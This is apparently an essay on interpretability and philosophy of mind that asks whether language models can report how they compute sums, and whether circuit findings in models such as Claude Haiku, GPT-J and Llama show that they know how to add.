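In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed an explanation for why models can report some internal information and not the rest. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates how the vector at a given layer affects what the model is likely to write, now or later:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{{\rm final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

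The first formula averages, over a thousand prompts, the effect that a small change at position *t* has on the final layer at the same and later positions *t*′. The second uses this average to turn a vector into a score for each word in the vocabulary. A word scores high if the vector makes the model more likely to write it at some point, though not necessarily next.

The J-space is the researchers' name for the part of the activations that a few of these word directions can describe. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, but the model's reports depend heavily on it. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then name it. When they replaced the J-space part of the chosen item with that of another item, the new item was among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials.
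Replacing the much larger remainder had this effect in only 5%.

A model can also use a number without having it in the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it has to track the length of each line. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties in the J-space didn't affect where it ended the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions in the prompt, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65.

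Haiku's addition may be like keeping track of the line width. Its features for "the sum is near 92" or "one number ends in 6, the other in 9" could affect the answer without the model being able to put them into words. This hasn't been shown for 36+59, and the lens is of limited use here because it detects concepts that correspond to single words, which neither of these does. Swaps of small numbers also often failed, which could mean either that the model computes with them outside the J-space or that the lens doesn't capture how it represents them.

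### Training models to explain themselves

Special training might teach a model to describe its own computations even if ordinary training doesn't. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to describe what the model's features respond to, predict the results of activation patching and state which parts of a prompt affect an answer. To teach the copy to describe a feature, they inserted the feature's vector into its input in place of a word and trained it to produce the description that an existing method had assigned to that feature.

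They then tested the copy on features left out of its training and on complete residual stream vectors. The table compares the copy with other models that had the same training and with two simpler methods. Both scores are out of 100. The first measures how well a description matches the reference description, and the second measures how well it predicts when a vector is active.

| Who describes Llama 3.1 8B | New features | Complete vectors |
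|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Training clearly helped, and a much larger model did worse than the copy on complete vectors. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own internals. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model in the same family, did about as well as the copy. The advantage may therefore come more from having similar internals than from privileged access.

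The method also gives the model the vector it has to describe, whereas Haiku would have to find the relevant vectors itself after answering 95. Addition would still suit this kind of training, because the plots of each feature over all 10,000 two-digit sums provide an exact description to check the model's description against.

Even a model's accurate report about itself can come from memory. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, using random weights for attributes such as the size or price of a flat. When the models later stated these weights, their answers correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, while guesses by models without this training hardly correlated with them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that the models may have stored a fact about the preferences during training and then recalled it without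 examining how they made a decision.

The same could happen with 36+59. A later model trained on Anthropic's paper could correctly describe two parallel pathways without drawing on its own calculation. Researchers could test for this by suppressing one pathway and checking whether the description changes too. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise argues that a report counts as introspection only if the state it describes helps cause the report.

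*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes looking for this connection in the network by testing whether a model's decisions and its reports about them share computational structure. During training, the paper's models learned to make decisions well before they could report on them faithfully, and the faithful reports then emerged abruptly. This fits the view that learning to do something and learning to describe it are separate, but it also shows that the second can eventually draw on the first.

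### Which result gets written

Being "in charge of" its arithmetic is different from being able to describe it. A model's being "in charge" can refer to the internal signals that determine which result it writes, the model's ability to calculate or not when told to, or the role of the assistant character that speaks to the user.

A model can compute a result without writing it, as Haiku does with the 9 in "(4 + 5) * 3". The features for 4+5 push Haiku towards writing 9 and also feed the 9 into the multiplication. Features that respond to the type of expression favour the second use. Lindsey and colleagues think the model may handle intermediate results this way in general, but their evidence here is one graph.

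The layer at which a result appears also matters. Anthropic researchers used the Jacobian lens to follow Claude Opus 4.5 as it calculated (4+17)\*2+7. The first intermediate result, 21, reached the top of the lens's list of tokens roughly 70% of the way through the layers. The second, 42, followed about eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Patching confirmed that the model depends on these values at those depths. The last few layers mainly represent the next token, so a result that the model has finished using by then is less likely to be written. The lens shows the results of the steps here, but not how the model adds 4 and 17. Nisbett and Wilson thought roughly the same of people, who they said can observe the results of their own thinking but not the process.

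*The Readout Shortcut* (2026) studied small models that were given written working. When the working ended in a misleading number, the Qwen and Llama models it tested gave that number as their answer more than 90% of the time. Removing that number while keeping the earlier steps raised Qwen's accuracy by 32 percentage points to 39.9%, and Llama's by 10 points to 18.3%. In about three quarters of the problems the models could now solve, the answer was one operation away from the last remaining number. So the models could do the arithmetic, but they had tended to copy the last number instead.

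### Calculating on request

Recent models solve more problems without visible reasoning, as Subramani's tests of GPT-6 Astra in late 2026 showed. Some can also do calculations unrelated to what they are writing. The researchers at Anthropic told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine" and then "seven". In the final layers it showed the rest of the word, and the model copied the sentence.

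They repeated this with other expressions and varied the instructions. Without any instruction to calculate, the answer almost never appeared in the lens. When they told the model to think about the problem, the answer appeared in a substantial share of trials, and more often in larger models. When they told the model to ignore the problem, the answer appeared less often, but still more often than without any instruction.

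Sonnet 4.5 can therefore keep an answer out of its text more reliably than it can avoid working it out. Its control over the calculation may also be less deliberate than it looks, because just mentioning a concept sometimes brought it into the J-space almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. The model's capacity is also limited, since it had difficulty with a multi-step calculation while holding an unrelated concept in mind.

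Lindsey found similar results with single words. Every Claude model tested represented a word such as "aquariums" more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as instructing the model to do so. In Opus 4.1, the word's representation had faded by the final layer, so it had practically no effect on the text. Lindsey notes that this kind of control may not require introspection.

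Open models can do something comparable with meaningless text. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer and Mayrink Verdun (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 four kinds of problem, one of which involved combining several numbers, and followed each problem with filler such as rows of dots. The models computed intermediate values at the filler positions, and a decoding method that saw only the hidden states recovered 82% to 94% of these values across the four tasks. Copying the stored information at those positions from one problem to another also transferred the answer.

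All these experiments concern whether a model does a calculation, not which method it uses. Telling Haiku to add by carrying might change its explanation without changing the two pathways. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Claude has trouble changing patterns outside the J-space on request. If the features for last digits and approximate sizes lie outside the J-space, an instruction may be able to make the model add without changing how it adds.

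### The assistant and the network

When a user talks to Claude, the network produces the words of a character, the assistant, which developers train into the model after it has learned to predict text. The "I" in "I added the ones" refers to the assistant, which raises the question of whether the assistant had any part in the adding.

The model doesn't need the assistant character to do arithmetic. GPT-J adds two-digit numbers although its makers never trained it to play an assistant. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku uses the same features for the bare prompt "calc: 36+59=" as it does when the assistant is asked the question in a conversation. The J-space also exists before the model is trained to play the assistant. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* concludes from this that the ability to reason with reportable information is separable from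 anything like a self.

On one view, the network does the addition, and the assistant is a character that only describes it, giving the sort of explanation a helpful speaker would give. This view fits Haiku's mistake, as well as earlier research that found that models represent the assistant in much the same way as other characters they can play.

But the character can influence what the network computes. The same paper compared a model before and after it was trained as an assistant. Both versions read a message from a user who had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose. The trained version had words like "dangerous" in its J-space while reading the message, but the earlier version had them only when it reached the reply. The researchers describe the assistant's point of view as taking over more of the J-space during this training. On this second view, the assistant helps determine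 which problems the network works on, even if it doesn't determine how the network adds.

Lindsey and colleagues found that conversations with a user activate "can't answer" features in Haiku by default, and that features for familiar people or topics suppress them. So Haiku answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about an unknown name. The researchers did not test whether the same features affect arithmetic.

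The assistant's apparent reactions don't always affect the text, either. In one experiment, researchers at Anthropic made Sonnet 4.5 begin its reply by choosing an option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" then became much more prominent in its J-space than in that of the version without assistant training. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option.

A third position is that the question is mistaken because there is only one network, with no separate assistant that could direct the calculation or fail to. The same weights produce the sum, the explanation and the character, and a prompt that changes the character changes the input to all of them. The other two views are not pointless even so, because one can still ask whether features that represent the assistant affect the features that add.

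Researchers could test whether playing a character changes Haiku's calculation or only its written answer by asking it to play someone who is bad at arithmetic and then giving it 36+59. If it writes "85" while its feature for sums ending in 95 is as active as usual, playing the character changes only the written answer. If the lookup or size features change too, it affects the calculation.

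## Whether the mechanism shows that a model knows how to add

People who argue about whether language models can really do arithmetic usually claim that a model only retrieves stored answers, that it has useful rules of thumb but no understanding of addition, or that it knows how to add. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so a circuit diagram is unlikely to end them. But each claim also implies something about the inside of the network that researchers can check.

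| Claim | Findings that would support it | Findings that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It only retrieves answers | Components that each respond to one sum; failure on sums missing from the training text | Components that work on large classes of sums and in unfamiliar settings |
| It has rules of thumb but no understanding | Rules that conflict or leave gaps | Rules that together fix the right answer across a whole range |
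| It knows how to add | A method that works for new numbers and wordings and controls what the model writes | A method that fails outside a narrow range, or whose results the model doesn't use |

### Block's machine and the stored answers

In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Programmers have listed every sensible conversation of a certain length, and the machine finds one that begins like the current one and gives the next line. Block argued that this machine could talk as sensibly as a person but would have no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

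Nobody could build Block's table, because the number of possible conversations is far too large. But a table of all two-digit sums has only 10,000 entries, so Block's machine is practical for these sums, and a perfect score doesn't rule out that a model works this way.

Evidence from inside the models can show whether a model looks up whole sums in a memorized table. Most of the important neurons in Llama 3 8B respond to large groups of sums. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same feature, for 6+9, to compute 36+59 and to predict the year of a journal volume. Replacing that feature changed the predicted year as expected. A table indexed by whole sums would have no entry shared by these two tasks.

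Haiku seems to store a table of one-digit sums, but so does anyone who uses the school method. The claim that these models *only* retrieve answers is therefore false, at least for the tasks that researchers have examined. A model may still only retrieve the answers to particular sums, such as 50+50, which it has probably seen many times. To find out, researchers would have to leave chosen sums out of the training data, which they have done with small networks but not with a large language model.

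### Shortcuts, and how people add

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers, which seems to support the second claim. But people who can add also rely on shortcuts.

In *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies* (1987), the psychologist Robert Siegler studied how children between kindergarten and second grade solve simple sums. When he asked them how they had solved each problem, they reported counting up from the larger number on only about a third of the problems (for 3+6, starting at six and counting three more). On the others they remembered the answer, counted both numbers from one, split the sum into easier ones or guessed. The same child often used several methods. Yet the children's average solution times fitted a leading theory that they count up from the larger number. Averaging over many prompts when studying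 a language model's circuits can likewise make several mechanisms look like one.

People also use estimation in arithmetic. In 1999, Stanislas Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues reported that they had taught new sums to Russian-English bilinguals in one language and tested them in both. People were slower to give exact answers in the language they hadn't trained in, but the language made no difference when they only had to estimate. The researchers inferred that people store exact sums in a form tied to language and estimate with a separate sense of quantity. Dehaene and Laurent Cohen had earlier described a man with brain damage who could no longer tell that 2+2=5 is wrong but still rejected 2+2=9.

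Haiku similarly uses separate pathways to estimate the answer and to find its last digit. When researchers suppressed its features for a last digit, its answer to 36+59 was wrong but stayed in the nineties. The comparison with people shows that combining estimates with remembered facts is no reason to deny that someone can add. It doesn't show that Haiku and people use the same mechanisms, and nothing suggests that Haiku's last-digit pathway is more verbal than its estimating pathway.

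A better argument for the second claim is that when a shortcut gives people an answer that looks wrong, they can stop and work it out with a slower method. A model that writes out its working can do this too, so the contrast applies mainly to mental arithmetic. None of the addition circuits described so far includes a step that checks the estimate against the last digit and starts again if they conflict.

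### Beckmann and Queloz on understanding

The most developed case for using the word "understanding" comes from two philosophers. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. They distinguish three levels:

- **Conceptual understanding:** the model has one feature for the many ways in which something can appear, such as descriptions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge.
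- **State-of-the-world understanding:** the model connects features in ways that match the facts, or keeps track of a changing situation such as the position in a board game.
- **Principled understanding:** the model replaces a collection of separate facts with a compact procedure that produces all of them.

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of the third level is the general procedure the small network developed for adding modulo 113. They argue that it meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding. The procedure unifies many facts under one principle, the trigonometric identities it relies on are true, and it extends to new cases.

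They are more cautious about language models, which they describe as a "motley mix" of mechanisms of very different quality. Good circuits work alongside shallow heuristics, which sometimes override them. Broad success therefore can't show which kind of mechanism produced a given answer, and they conclude that these models' understanding doesn't justify the trust we give to minds that rely on a few unifying principles.

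The modular network is better evidence of a general procedure than of understanding. The adder in a pocket calculator is also a compact circuit that covers many cases, and few people would say it understands addition. Hauser, in *Why Isn’t My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, shows how hard it is to justify that reaction. His calculator calculates, and calculating seems to be a kind of thinking, so the calculator should think. He argues that most standards that would exclude the calculator either exclude people as well or are impossible to verify.

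Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network discovered its procedure, while engineers designed the calculator's. They describe principled understanding as something a model achieves by discovering an algorithm. But then two identical circuits could differ in understanding because one was trained and the other designed, and examining the finished circuits would not reveal the difference.

In a later paper, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) judge the mixture more favourably. They describe the "heuristic exclusion fallacy", in which someone finds that a simple heuristic contributes to an answer, sees that it wouldn't be enough by itself, and concludes that the answer doesn't come from a sound method. Their counterexample is how Haiku adds 36 and 59. Neither "near 92" nor "ends in 5" gives the answer alone, but together they leave only 95.

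This refutes the inference, but it doesn't establish that Haiku's method is sound, because the estimate also has to be close enough every time. Haiku's perfect score on two-digit sums suggests that it is, within that range. By contrast, most of the wrong numbers GPT-J gives have the right last digit but the wrong size. Whether a mixture of shortcuts is a sound method therefore depends on the model and the range of numbers, and researchers have to test each case.

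Queloz and Beckmann also redefine understanding in a model. They say a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from "sound circuitry". The circuitry's components must reflect the structure of the problem well enough to solve it, the case must activate them in the right way, and they must control the output. The model doesn't have to use the same circuitry every time. Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the *depth* of an understanding, which grows with the accuracy and generality of the circuitry, from its *hold*, which is how reliably that circuitry determines the output.

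Their best example from arithmetic is the set of 28 neurons that helps Llama 3.1 8B with sums, months, weekdays and hours. They call this "a truly general and reliable algorithm", which goes beyond the evidence. The plain sums in the experiments used numbers up to 100, and even in that range the neurons did worse without the rest of their layer.

*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) objects to the general approach, arguing that the explanations in Anthropic's circuit work depend on categories, relationships and labels that people supplied. This is less of a problem for addition than for most subjects, because researchers can check a label such as "the sum ends in 5" against every two-digit sum, although they have no comparable way to check the label "understands".

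*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that matching circuits to everyday psychological categories is too fragile to be useful, and proposes combining mechanistic tools with severe tests of behaviour in many contexts. Queloz and Beckmann partly agree, since they say that any claim of understanding must specify a range of cases. But they also argue that people can't avoid asking whether a model understands. A doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis has to distinguish pattern-matching that follows the structure of the disease from pattern-matching that doesn't, which is largely the old distinction between understanding and parroting. The need is less pressing for sums, because anyone can check them with a calculator.

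### Knowing how and knowing that

The third claim is that the model knows *how* to add, which may require less than understanding. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing a fact, such as that Paris is in France, from having an ability, such as knowing how to swim. He argued that abilities don't reduce to knowledge of facts. Consulting a rule is itself something one can do intelligently or stupidly, so if doing anything intelligently required first consulting a rule, consulting that rule would require a further rule, and so on without end. Someone can therefore play chess well without being able to state the principles behind good play, or know the principles and play badly.

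On this view, Haiku's mistaken description of how it added 36 and 59 shows that it lacks some knowledge about its adding, but isn't evidence against its knowing how to add. Likewise, a model that recites the school method correctly may still be unable to add.

But Ryle thought that knowing how to do something takes more than regular success. Someone who knows how also notices and corrects mistakes and copes with new situations. A clock keeps good time and a trained seal performs its tricks, but he called neither intelligent.

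Llama 3.1 8B meets this standard only in part. It uses the same neurons for several kinds of question, which suggests it can handle variety. But *Arithmetic in the Wild* also reports that it can't do modular arithmetic when asked directly for remainders on division by 7, 12 or 24. Questions about months require the same calculation with 12, and Llama answers most of them correctly if they add no more than a year. Its ability therefore depends on how the problem is presented.

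In people, the abilities to do something, explain it and spot errors in it usually go together. Queloz and Beckmann point out that in a language model these abilities may depend on separate components. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem that used it, and then correctly judged that the words it had chosen didn't rhyme. Whether a model knows how to add may also depend on whether we mean calculating, explaining or checking.

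### Plus and quus

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that a model with a table of memorised sums wouldn't be competent at addition, because it couldn't apply the table to new cases. They also argue that a model with a general method would be competent even if people add differently. But a complete table for numbers below 100 leaves no new cases in that range. Anyone who denies that a model that uses this table can add has to appeal to the fact that addition continues beyond 99. What makes it true that a system with limits is following the rule for addition, rather than another rule that gives the same answers within those limits?

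Saul Kripke raised this question about people in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defined a function called quus:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x,y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, so all your past answers fit both plus and quus. Asked for 68+57, you say 125. A sceptic replies that you have always meant quus by "+", so you should say 5. You may cite any kind of fact about yourself in response, including facts about your mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the fact must make it true that you meant plus, and it must justify 125 as the answer you *ought* to give.

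This rule is easy to exclude for GPT-J, because researchers have run the model on all sums of numbers up to 99 and would have noticed if its answers switched to 5. But the sceptic can propose a rule that switches only for numbers larger than anyone has tested. *Can Calculators Add?* (2021) describes a calculator that can't handle numbers above 100, and argues that no fact determines whether it computes plus or a version of quus that differs only above 100.

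A circuit can provide evidence that a list of past answers does not. To compute quus, which matches addition for small numbers but gives 5 for larger ones, a network needs some component that detects large numbers and promotes "5". If researchers have traced a calculation from input to output and found no such component, they have some reason to expect that the network won't suddenly switch to answering "5" in similar cases.

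Larger numbers may not be similar cases, though, and GPT-J's own circles show why. The four circles of the Clock account can't tell 25 from 125, so taken alone they compute

$$a \boxplus b = (a+b) \bmod 100$$

This function is a kind of quus that comes from an actual model. It agrees with plus when the sum is below 100, but gives 25 for 68+57.

GPT-J as a whole doesn't compute this function. Of the 10,000 two-digit sums, 5,050 have answers below 100. GPT-J gets about 8,050 right, so at least 3,000 of its right answers are 100 or more. Something besides the circles must therefore distinguish 125 from 25. An account can fit small sums perfectly and still describe the wrong function. GPT-J's number vectors also change abruptly at 100, so a circuit found below that point is weak evidence of how it adds three-digit numbers.

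Kripke extended the problem to machines in a lecture that Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs. The lecture's example is multiplication:

1. A physical machine has limited storage, so it can't give the right product for every pair of numbers.
2. An ideal program could, but every machine that runs the program eventually breaks down. Everything the machine will ever do also fits a function that departs from multiplication only at some enormous number.
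3. One might reply that the machine *would* give the right product if it didn't malfunction. But to malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, so this reply already assumes which function the machine is supposed to compute.

The points about breakdown and malfunction apply to addition too. The point about storage doesn't, because, as Kripke explained in the lecture, a machine with limited storage can add even though it can't multiply.

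A calculator is supposed to do what its designers intended, but nobody designed GPT-J's method of adding. If we call its 1,950 wrong answers errors, we assume that it is supposed to add. Without that assumption, they could be correct values of some unusual function that GPT-J computes perfectly.

Training might supply the missing purpose. Beckmann and Queloz report an argument by Mollo and Millière that training selects a model's internal states for their effects and so gives them functions, which they can fail to perform. Training made "95" more likely after "36+59=", so on this view "85" is a failure. But the training text contains only finitely many sums, so it fits plus and also fits a rule that differs from plus only on numbers too large to appear in any text. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* replies that the usual way of saying which function a machine computes avoids this objection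 without being circular, which would help models as much as calculators.

Kripke's problem applies to people too, whose brains also malfunction and eventually fail, so it is no reason to deny models something we grant to people. Under the solution Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, we may say that someone means plus if their answers agree with the community's in enough cases, regardless of the inner mechanism that produces them. If that standard applies to models at all, Haiku meets it for two-digit sums.

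### The right sum inside a wrong answer

Some models seem to have the right result internally but write a wrong one. Cognitive scientists describe such cases with a distinction between competence and performance that goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf adapt it to models. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. For example, a student can perform well without competence by cheating, or fail from nerves despite knowing the material.

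The small network that adds modulo 113 is the clearest case in arithmetic of a model that contains a sound method but still gives wrong answers. For thousands of epochs, it did badly on unseen sums because its memorised answers interfered with the general method. Queloz and Beckmann list three other reasons why sound circuitry may not lead to a right answer: the circuitry may stay inactive, the model may apply it incorrectly, or a single forward pass may not leave enough room for the computation.

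Any failure can then be blamed on something other than a lack of competence, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns that such explanations need independent evidence. Queloz and Beckmann describe how a study by Rai and colleagues could provide it. Models in the study failed to balance parentheses because unreliable mechanisms overwhelmed reliable ones, and strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that we shouldn't expect perfect scores from a model, since we often ignore people's slips when we judge what they know.

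For addition, the best evidence of this kind comes from the month questions. When Llama 3.1 8B names the wrong month, it has often computed the right sum. There is a good case that it knows the sum, because when researchers copied its internal values from the question about twenty months after October into an ordinary addition prompt, Llama could answer 30. Llama itself can therefore use these values, without a probe to interpret them.

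The argument against saying that Llama knows how to add is that it didn't use the sum to reach the right month in the original run. The sum led to a right answer only after the researchers moved it to a different prompt. A person who knew that the sum was 30 could normally say so, check the month against it and correct the mistake.

The disagreement is smaller if we specify what Llama is supposed to know. The experiment is good evidence that it can add 10 and 20, and Llama's wrong answer is good evidence that it can't reliably convert the sum, 30, into a month. By Queloz and Beckmann's definition, Llama doesn't understand what it is doing when it gets this question wrong, because sound circuitry for the whole task doesn't control its output. But it may still understand the addition, which is only part of the task.

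The evidence from Qwen3-4B is weaker. A probe can recover some of the right digits when the model writes wrong ones, but the researchers trained the probe on the right answers, so it may do part of the calculation itself. If the vector contains the column total and a rough estimate of the carry, a probe can combine them even if the model never does. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their maps and probes didn't locate the full circuit. When they re-prompted the model, it corrected only 0.08% of its wrong digits, and it is hard to say that a model knows something it can't use even when it gets another chance. Their other figures for re-prompting are hard to reconcile, since overall accuracy fell although almost all the right digits supposedly survived.

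### What a partial account can settle

One well-tested mechanism that works across many sums is enough to disprove the claim that a model only retrieves answers, even if most of the network remains unexplained. A partial account can also disprove the claim that the model's rules of thumb are unrelated to one another. In Haiku, the rules are connected, and one produces a result that the next uses.

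The claim that a model knows how to add covers every sum in some range, so the unexplained parts of the mechanism matter. They could include a component that takes over for large numbers, a shortcut that handles easy sums, or a step that discards the right result. Testing the model on all 10,000 two-digit sums is better evidence that it adds them reliably than any circuit is. Nobody can test every ten-digit sum, so a claim about those would have to rest on the mechanism, and the accounts of carrying are among the least complete.

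Whether the model understands addition depends on what understanding requires, so even a complete account of the mechanism wouldn't settle the question. If understanding requires only a reliable method that controls the answer, Haiku probably understands two-digit sums. If it also requires noticing errors or being able to explain the method used, the evidence so far suggests that Haiku doesn't understand them.
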